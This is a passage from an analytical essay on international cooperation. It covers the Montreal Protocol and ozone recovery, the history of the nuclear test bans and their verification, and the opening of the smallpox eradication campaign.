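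The negotiators also had to deal with countries that might stay out and take over the business that members gave up. They required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members could still make CFC refrigerators, but each country that joined the treaty shrank their export market and gave them another reason to join. Trade limits can help make an agreement self-enforcing in this way. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992.

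Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and wanted refrigerators. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got ten extra years to meet each target, and could increase their use up to that limit in the meantime. China and India both refused to sign in 1987, though if they alone had reached the limit, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986.

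They joined after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay the extra cost of switching. For example, if a factory can install a new CFC production line for $2 million or an ozone-safe one for $3 million, the fund can pay the difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million promised if China and India joined. In November 2026, members agreed a package of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty for the UN.

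Expert panels report to the treaty's members at least every four years on the atmosphere, the effects of ultraviolet light and the available alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. Many of the people on the technology panel work for companies that use or make the chemicals, so they know which replacements work. This arrangement helped the members tighten the treaty, but it also left them relying on industry's figures.

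Treaty members have mostly helped countries that fall behind. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not end CFC production on time, other members agreed on a new timetable with it, and donors paid about $19 million to close its CFC factories. Production ended in 2000.

### Did substitutes make the treaty possible?

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that industry already had substitutes. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for them in the 1970s. In 1986 it told officials that replacements could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. That autumn an American industry group supported limits on the growth of CFCs. American producers expected new rules at home and wanted their European competitors to face them too. On this view, DuPont saw a chance to replace a cheap product with an expensive one, and governments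 signed a treaty that suited the biggest producer.

The order of events fits badly with the idea that DuPont had been waiting to profit from a ban. The company had dropped most of its search for CFC substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. When the negotiators met in Montreal, no replacement for the main uses was on sale, and the leading candidates still needed years of toxicity tests. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators that the company stop making CFCs. On 15 March, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

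Benedick concluded that the treaty created the market for substitutes by making future demand certain. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on what happened after 1987. Companies that had to cut their use looked for alternatives and compared results on the technology panel. When the panel reported that deeper cuts were feasible, the parties adopted them at their next meeting, and companies kept searching. Many of the solutions came from firms that used CFCs rather than firms that made them. AT&T, for example, tested a cleaning fluid based on a compound from orange peel. Northern Telecom, a Canadian telephone company, spent about $1 million to remove CFC-113 from its factories and reportedly saved $4 million.

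Eugenie Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021) compares the number of patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes with the number about other hazardous chemicals that the treaty didn't cover. Work on CFC substitutes rose sharply after 1987 relative to work on the other chemicals. That is good evidence that regulation led to most of the substitutes, though it worked quickly because chemists already knew where to look. The first target, a 50 per cent cut, was also easier than it sounds, because a country that still used CFCs in spray cans could get much of the way there just by banning that use.

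The treaty narrowly passes the cost test. Companies and governments gave up something profitable, but for most of the rich countries the sacrifice was small compared with what they stood to gain. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the treaty would cost $235 billion worldwide between 1987 and 2060 and bring $459 billion in benefits to fisheries, farming and materials, not counting the roughly 330,000 skin cancer deaths it would prevent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing Montreal with the Kyoto climate treaty, stresses that the United States expected to gain even if it acted alone.

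### The world without the treaty

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated the default path in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), using a model that simulates the chemistry, winds and temperature of the atmosphere together. They assumed that CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year from 1974. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. The hole over Antarctica lasted all year, and another opened over the Arctic. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics collapsed, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 sunburning radiation in northern summers had more than doubled.

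Paul Young and colleagues extended this work in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (2021). Ultraviolet light damages plants, and damaged plants absorb less carbon dioxide. Young's team put the extra radiation from a similar scenario into a vegetation model and found that plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That would have added 0.5 to 1 degree of warming, on top of about 1.7 degrees from the CFCs themselves, which are also strong greenhouse gases. The plant estimate is less certain than the CFC estimate because researchers have tested few species, mostly with much smaller increases in ultraviolet light.

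Both models leave out how people would have reacted to the damage. Growth of 3 per cent a year from 1974 to 2065 multiplies production almost fifteenfold. Governments would surely have acted once people in Washington could get sunburned in about five minutes, so the results show the danger the treaty removed rather than forecast what would have happened without it.

Some countries might have cut CFC emissions without any treaty. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that by 1989 many countries had already reduced emissions by more than the treaty required, and that richer countries had reduced them more. They read this as evidence that governments were following their own interests and that the treaty only formalized what they were already doing. But the treaty's first limits took effect only in mid-1989, and countries that had just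 signed had good reason to start early. Their argument also covers only the first, modest cuts. China kept increasing its CFC production for most of the 1990s, under the grace period, and then shut it down with money from the fund. It is hard to see why it would have done so without the treaty.

A shorter simulation depends less on guesses about the distant future. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) ran one from the late 1980s to 2013, a period short enough to make 3 per cent growth a reasonable assumption. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would already have been about 40 per cent larger, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. These findings are enough for the treaty to pass the counterfactual test, even without the catastrophe projected for 2065.

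### The state of the ozone layer

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average area of 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season. In 2026 the average over the same weeks was 25 million, a third larger. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, ranked the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of records, and Newman said it had reached a size not seen in a decade.

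Weather can explain the difference. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere changes by only a few per cent in a year, which is too little to account for it. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, forms around Antarctica and traps the cold air in which ice clouds develop. Large atmospheric waves rise from below and disturb the vortex, letting in warmer air. In August 2025 the vortex was weaker than normal, which helped keep temperatures above average and probably made the hole smaller, according to the American scientists' report quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). In August and September 2026 the waves were unusually weak. The strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the pole than usual and enclosed a larger area of cold air.

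Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000. The ozone inside the hole was also less depleted than in the worst holes of ten or twenty years ago, although the reading above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units on 17 October.

Because the weather causes such large swings in ozone, recovery is hard to tell from a run of mild years. In *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues distinguished the two using a method that climate scientists had developed to detect global warming. They first ran simulations in which the ozone-destroying chemicals declined, and noted in which months and at which heights ozone came back. This pattern was the fingerprint. Weather might raise ozone in one October, but it is unlikely to produce the whole pattern.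 They then ran simulations without the decline, to see how often natural variation produced something similar, and looked for the fingerprint in satellite measurements since 2005. By 2018 the match was strong enough to rule out natural variation with 95 per cent confidence.

This evidence shows that the decline in the chemicals is healing the ozone layer, but not that the treaty caused the decline. The evidence for that second link comes from the production records that countries submit, and the link is hard to doubt. The Ozone Secretariat says treaty members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

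In 2022 the scientific expert panel projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The panel's 2026 assessment may change these dates. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full report is due at the end of the year. In November 2026 NOAA's scientists still expected recovery later this century.

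### Cheating and loopholes

The treaty must last until the 2060s, which leaves decades in which members could break it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. They inferred this from how fast the gas was disappearing. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about one part in 52 of the world's CFC-11 each year. In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes, it loses 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes, another 65,000 tonnes must have entered the air.

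Some of that gas leaks from old refrigerators and foam in buildings, but those leaks should shrink over time. Montzka and colleagues found that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and other pollutants in the same air pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then telephoned and visited Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

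In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with wind patterns, to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise. The extra emissions probably delayed ozone recovery only briefly. The case is encouraging for verification, but the treaty had little to do with the detection. National reports had missed the production entirely, and scientists found it with instruments they ran for research. Nobody has traced the rest of the rise, partly because few stations could detect emissions from other regions.

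Legal emissions are now a larger problem. The negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up as ingredients, or feedstocks, for other products, because they expected well-run plants to leak only about 0.5 per cent of them and the trade to shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. They used atmospheric measurements and industry data to estimate a typical leak of 3.6 per cent, and 4.3 per cent for carbon tetrachloride, the most important of these chemicals.

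They then projected the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions, measured as equivalent chlorine. With leaks of 0.5 per cent from 2024, the total returns to its 1980 level in 2066. With leaks at today's rate, it returns in 2073, a delay of seven years (range six to eleven). If feedstock production keeps growing until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay is well over ten years. These delays are for chlorine and should not be added to the recovery dates for ozone. Outside the polar regions, ozone can recover before chlorine returns to its 1980 level, because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone.

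Some of the growth comes from the treaty's own success, because manufacturers make many of the replacements for HFCs from carbon tetrachloride. Members who keep their promises under the Kigali Amendment therefore increase demand for a feedstock that harms ozone. They are keeping those promises fairly well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Another part of the growth comes from a plastic used in electric car batteries. Cleaner factories would solve most of the problem, since the 0.5 per cent rate was an estimate for well-run plants in the 1990s. But members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

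The treaty has proved durable so far, and its members have tightened it over almost forty years. But they still depend on measurements that nobody is obliged to pay for. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members discussed observations showing higher emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries report. They also discussed new stations in regions that the network covers poorly, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

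## The nuclear test bans

The ozone negotiators started with a weak treaty and tightened it. Governments that wanted to control nuclear weapons started with an ambitious plan to put the world's atomic industry under international management. When that failed, they spent half a century trying to end test explosions, a narrower aim.

### The plan for international control

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs. Baruch proposed an international authority that would manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs in the last of several stages. Any country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent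 member of the Security Council could veto.

Baruch had adapted the plan from a report by consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted the authority to run the dangerous plants itself. It would spread the plants among several countries so that none would gain much if the scheme collapsed.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the Security Council veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

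In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study meant to draw lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this failure "overdetermined", because several obstacles stood in the way and removing one would not have been enough. One obstacle was the order of the plan's stages. The first was a survey of Soviet raw materials, after which the United States could have left the plan with the results and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the secrecy of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

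Even if the stages had been fair, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where the Soviet atomic sites were and how to bomb them. Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, but it ended in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

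Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two powers of equal strength or Stalin's death in 1945. That seems right, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. It is still remarkable that the United States officially offered to give up the most powerful weapon in history while no other country had it. But by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

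### Fallout and the campaign against it

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb and roughly twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks. In the United States, support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957.

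Part of the public's fear was of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats like calcium. Rain carried it onto pastures, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk stored the strontium in their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and doctors in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth so they could measure the strontium-90 in them.

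The survey's best-known result is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* credits the survey's findings with leading to the 1963 test ban, but this figure cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Eric Reiss, a doctor whose wife Louise directed the survey in its first years, testified to the Senate in 1963, but he could only have described the teeth of children born in the 1950s. The appeal for teeth, which reached tens of thousands of families, probably mattered more than any single number.

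### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly because of how the world saw his country. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to continue.

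In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. The United States was about to begin its own series, and Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick. In August he proposed a one-year pause, to start on 31 October along with negotiations for a treaty. All three countries hurried to test as much as they could before that date. The pause lasted almost three years, without inspections or a treaty.

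On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began its largest series of nuclear tests yet. One bomb, tested in October, had a yield of about 50 megatons. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable for new tests, in case it looked like a plan to break the moratorium.

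The moratorium meets the criteria for aim and cost but clearly fails the one for durability. It held while both leaders wanted it to, but a government could gain a lead by preparing in secret and leaving first.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the air can be detected by its sound waves, its radio pulse and the radioactive debris that drifts across borders. If the bomb goes off deep enough underground, the debris stays there and the main evidence is a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. In 1958 the only accepted way to tell them apart was the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down.

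That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could identify 90 per cent of underground events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which might number 20 to 100 a year.

The following January, American negotiators announced that new data showed the problem was far worse than they had thought. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton test. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the mistake to several errors that all raised the estimate. For example, Romney thought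 the world had about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500.

He also seems to have misjudged the magnitude that a bomb of a given size produces. If *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, the formula he apparently used, based on tests in Nevada, was

m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y

On this formula a tremor of magnitude 4.75 means a bomb of about 19 kilotons. The later formula for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is

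m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, believing that smaller ones were too hard to police. A given explosion produces a stronger signal at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so a tremor of that magnitude there means a bomb of only 2.5 kilotons. The ban would therefore have covered much smaller Soviet bombs than American officials realised. Air Force scientists soon doubted the earthquake numbers as well, but the work was so highly classified that the correction took several years, according to Burr and Montford.

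Opponents of a ban also argued that countries could hide tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling, could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Small trials with ordinary explosives confirmed the principle but suggested a smaller reduction. Decoupling a nuclear test was difficult in practice. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons (0.1 kilotons), at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity.

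The main dispute in the negotiations was how many sites inspectors could visit each year. The American figure of 20 was based on checking a fifth of the suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. If inspectors choose at random, a government that hides one test runs a 20 per cent risk of a visit to the site. If it hides five, the risk of at least one such visit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Inspecting a sample could therefore deter a programme of secret tests, although it would probably miss a single test.

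The number of inspection visits needed depends on the number of suspicious tremors. By August 1962, better data had cut the estimate for the Soviet Union to 10 or 15 a year above magnitude 4.75. A fifth of that is two or three, the number Nikita Khrushchev offered that winter. President John F. Kennedy asked for eight to ten and privately would have considered five or six. The Americans had reason to ask for more, because they had dropped the threshold and would have had to check smaller tremors too. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Khrushchev would not go above three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the same fear that had been an obstacle to the Baruch Plan.

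Without Romney's numbers, the two sides might have agreed on inspections. A complete ban would probably still have failed, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing and too few members of Congress supported a ban. By the late 1960s, however, seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had designed.

### The 1963 treaty and what it changed

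The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into looking for something they could agree on. They also shared an interest in isolating China, which was close to its first bomb. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text within ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It doesn't provide for inspections, because each side could detect such tests from its own territory.

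The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in return for promises, including a large programme of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the air. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The yearly totals of tests, which vary slightly between lists, show the treaty's effect.

| Year | All nuclear tests | Tests in the air or under water |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 116 | about 100 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
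| 1960 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 | about 60 |
| 1962 | 178 | about 120 |
| 1963 | 50 | 0 |
| 1964 | 60 | 1 |
| 1968 | 79 | 6 |
| 1984 | 57 | 0 |

The change was also measurable in the air. Neutrons from an atmospheric explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that also occurs naturally. By the mid-1960s the tests had nearly doubled its concentration in the air of the northern hemisphere. The excess then fell by half in little more than a decade, because the oceans and plants were absorbing the carbon and the three treaty powers had stopped adding more. Decay contributed almost nothing, since carbon-14 takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity.

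France and China never signed the treaty, so they offer a rough comparison. France tested in the air over the South Pacific until 1974 and China did so until 1980, which suggests that nuclear powers did not simply lose interest in atmospheric tests around 1963. Their tests totaled about 30 megatons, compared with roughly 250 for the tests of 1961 and 1962. The comparison is imperfect because France and China were new nuclear powers with more to learn. The Americans also had their own reasons to go underground, since they were tired of waiting weeks for the right wind and their new strategy needed fewer very large warheads. But the superpowers held more than a hundred tests in the air in 1962, even though they already knew how to test underground. As a way to end most fallout, the treaty passes all four tests.

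The treaty's supporters had also hoped to slow the arms race, but on that goal it fails the counterfactual test. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The world had roughly 33,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty was signed and 70,000 by 1986. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine and reduced the fallout that had angered the public. Underground tests still sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" kept the two governments from publicly criticising each other over possible breaches.

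### A complete ban that is not in force

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for new warheads. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations for a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. France and China said they needed a few last tests, and finished them in 1996. India then blocked the consensus the Geneva conference required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Bill Clinton signed for the United States two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts.

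The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. These countries had nuclear reactors at the time, and the rule was meant to bring in every state that might build a bomb. It also gives each of the 44 a veto. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that together made up two-thirds of world CFC use, and it took effect in sixteen months. By late 2026, 188 countries had signed the test ban and 179 had ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not among the 179, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

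The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, went ahead with the monitoring network anyway and runs most of the planned 337 stations and laboratories. They detect tremors, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Seismometers can show that something exploded, but only radioactive material proves that the explosion was nuclear.

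North Korea's six nuclear tests have shown what the monitoring system can detect. The first bomb, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, well below what the Geneva experts of 1958 thought they could identify reliably. More than twenty seismic stations picked it up, although the network was far from complete, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of xenon gas that matched the explosion. No station found any radioactive trace of the 2009 test, and xenon from the 2013 test reached a Japanese station only after 55 days. The sixth bomb, in September 2017, caused a tremor of magnitude 6.1, and analysts put its yield above 100 kilotons.

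The CTBTO cannot legally send inspectors until the treaty takes effect, and its monitoring network can miss very small explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of holding a secret test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal. China denies this. The CTBTO said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart that day, but that they were too weak for it to determine their cause.

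### Why states have kept to it

Since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996, the only confirmed nuclear explosions have been those of India and Pakistan in 1998 and of North Korea, none of which had signed it. Most signatories had no nuclear weapons to test, so the record is less impressive than it looks. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) reports a diplomatic success for a region that suffered greatly from other countries' tests, but Tonga gave up no weapons programme. The evidence about restraint comes from the nine countries with nuclear weapons.

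Computer simulation is a large part of why the older nuclear powers stopped testing. The United States held more than 1,000 tests, and its laboratories check ageing warheads using data from those tests, powerful lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes another such tool, a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. France and China also finished the tests they wanted before agreeing to stop.

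A test ban also favors the country that is ahead. Bethe's advisers told Eisenhower in 1958 that more testing by both sides would erode the American lead. China has held only 45 tests, so it would learn more from another one than the United States would. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes specialists who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The halt is therefore partly self-enforcing, because the country best prepared to break it would gain least if every country tested.

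Neither explanation fits India and Pakistan, which have each tested only a few times and would learn much from more tests. Some Indian scientists say that the hydrogen bomb their country tested in 1998 did not work properly. Yet India has not tested again, largely because of how other governments would respond. The 1998 tests brought sanctions, and the 2008 deal that reopened nuclear trade with India rested on its promise not to test. Other governments penalize testing because they regard it as unacceptable, so the norm helps restrain even a government that does not share it. It has not stopped North Korea, which tested six times under sanctions.

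### Testing since 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, saying it was matching the United States, which had never ratified, but it remains a signatory. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people thought Trump meant missile tests. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

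Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In August the European Union urged more countries to ratify the test ban, while a shortage of money was threatening the monitoring work (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

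By early December 2026 nobody had confirmed a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017. On 30 September the United States set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada, in an experiment that NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads, said would help it detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the blast to the allegations against China. A week later *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments were talking about letting each other's officials visit nuclear sites. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three such visits a year.

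## Smallpox eradication and the eradication campaigns that fell short

In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries work together to eradicate smallpox. The virus covered people in blisters, killed a fifth or more of those who caught its severe form, and left many survivors scarred or blind. Doctors had been able to prevent it since 1796, when Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild relative, protects against it. By the 1950s rich countries had eliminated the disease through vaccination, but they had to keep vaccinating because travellers still brought it in from Asia, Africa and South America.

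### Two votes

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed smallpox eradication to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member governments. He said that his own country, despite its size, had stopped smallpox by 1936 with compulsory vaccination, and that the world could do the same within ten years. The Soviet Union also stood to gain, because people arriving from Afghanistan and Iran were still carrying the disease into its Central Asian republics.

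The fullest account of what followed is *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), which WHO published. Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who ran the campaign from Geneva, helped write it, so it is very well informed but hardly neutral.

The Assembly approved Zhdanov's goal unanimously in 1959. WHO estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people in affected countries would cost about $98 million, but it planned to spend about $190,000 on smallpox in 1960. Fenner and colleagues note that no delegate mentioned the gap. For the next seven years, WHO had one medical officer working on smallpox at headquarters and four or five in the field. Some historians think the national campaigns of those years achieved more than the official history suggests. Still, the unanimous vote is poor evidence of commitment because it required almost no money from the countries that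 voted for it.

In 1966 WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked for $2.4 million a year for smallpox eradication. France, with Soviet support, proposed a smaller WHO budget that left about $1 million for smallpox, and the United States proposed one with $1.4 million. Both proposals failed. Candau's budget then passed by 60 votes to 26, two more than the two-thirds majority it needed and the narrowest margin in WHO's history.

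Rich countries opposed the smallpox funding mainly because they objected in principle to WHO's budget growing faster than their economies. The American share was about $800,000 a year, while officials thought the United States was spending $20 million a year on smallpox vaccination. A later study put the true cost of protecting the country at $150 million.

### Rivals with the same enemy

The Intensified Programme began on 1 January 1967, with a target of ten years. The United States had joined partly for the sake of its reputation. The historian Erez Manela explains in a passage on the website Bunk that the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poorer countries and that an American-backed campaign against malaria was failing. Henderson, an American, became head of the smallpox unit, and later said that Candau expected the programme to fail and wanted an American to take the blame.

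The two superpowers mostly worked in different places. The United States ran and largely paid for the campaign in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union supplied vaccine to India, Afghanistan and other countries. From 1958 to 1979 the Soviet Union gave more than 1,400 million doses, against about 190 million from the United States. The programme's accounts for 1967 to 1979 list only $8.8 million in Soviet contributions and $25 million in American ones. But according to Fenner and colleagues, donors valued their vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, about half of what it cost rich countries to make, so the accounts understate the Soviet share.

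Cooperating against smallpox was easier than agreeing on a test ban because neither side had to give up or reveal a weapon. When international inspectors came to Indonesia in 1974 to check that smallpox had gone, officials told them they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. Khrushchev could not have made that offer about nuclear sites. But Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had been making smallpox for use as a weapon while it cooperated on eradication.

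### From vaccinating everyone to surrounding each case

The 1967 plan asked countries to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of their people and to set up a system for finding and stopping outbreaks. Health officials were used to mass vaccination, but few had tried to track a disease case by case.

Both tasks needed a vaccine that stayed potent in transit. The older liquid vaccine spoiled within days in tropical heat, but freeze-dried vaccine, a powder that workers mixed with fluid on the spot, could last a month at 37°C. In 1967 a survey found that much of the vaccine in use was too weak or had not been properly tested. WHO arranged for laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands to test batches, and sent consultants to producers in poorer countries. By 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were making about 250 million doses a year.

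The bifurcated needle used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and a villager could learn to use it in minutes. Benjamin Rubin of the American company Wyeth designed it in the 1960s, with two short prongs that hold a tiny drop of vaccine between them. The vaccinator dips the needle in the vial and jabs the arm about fifteen times.

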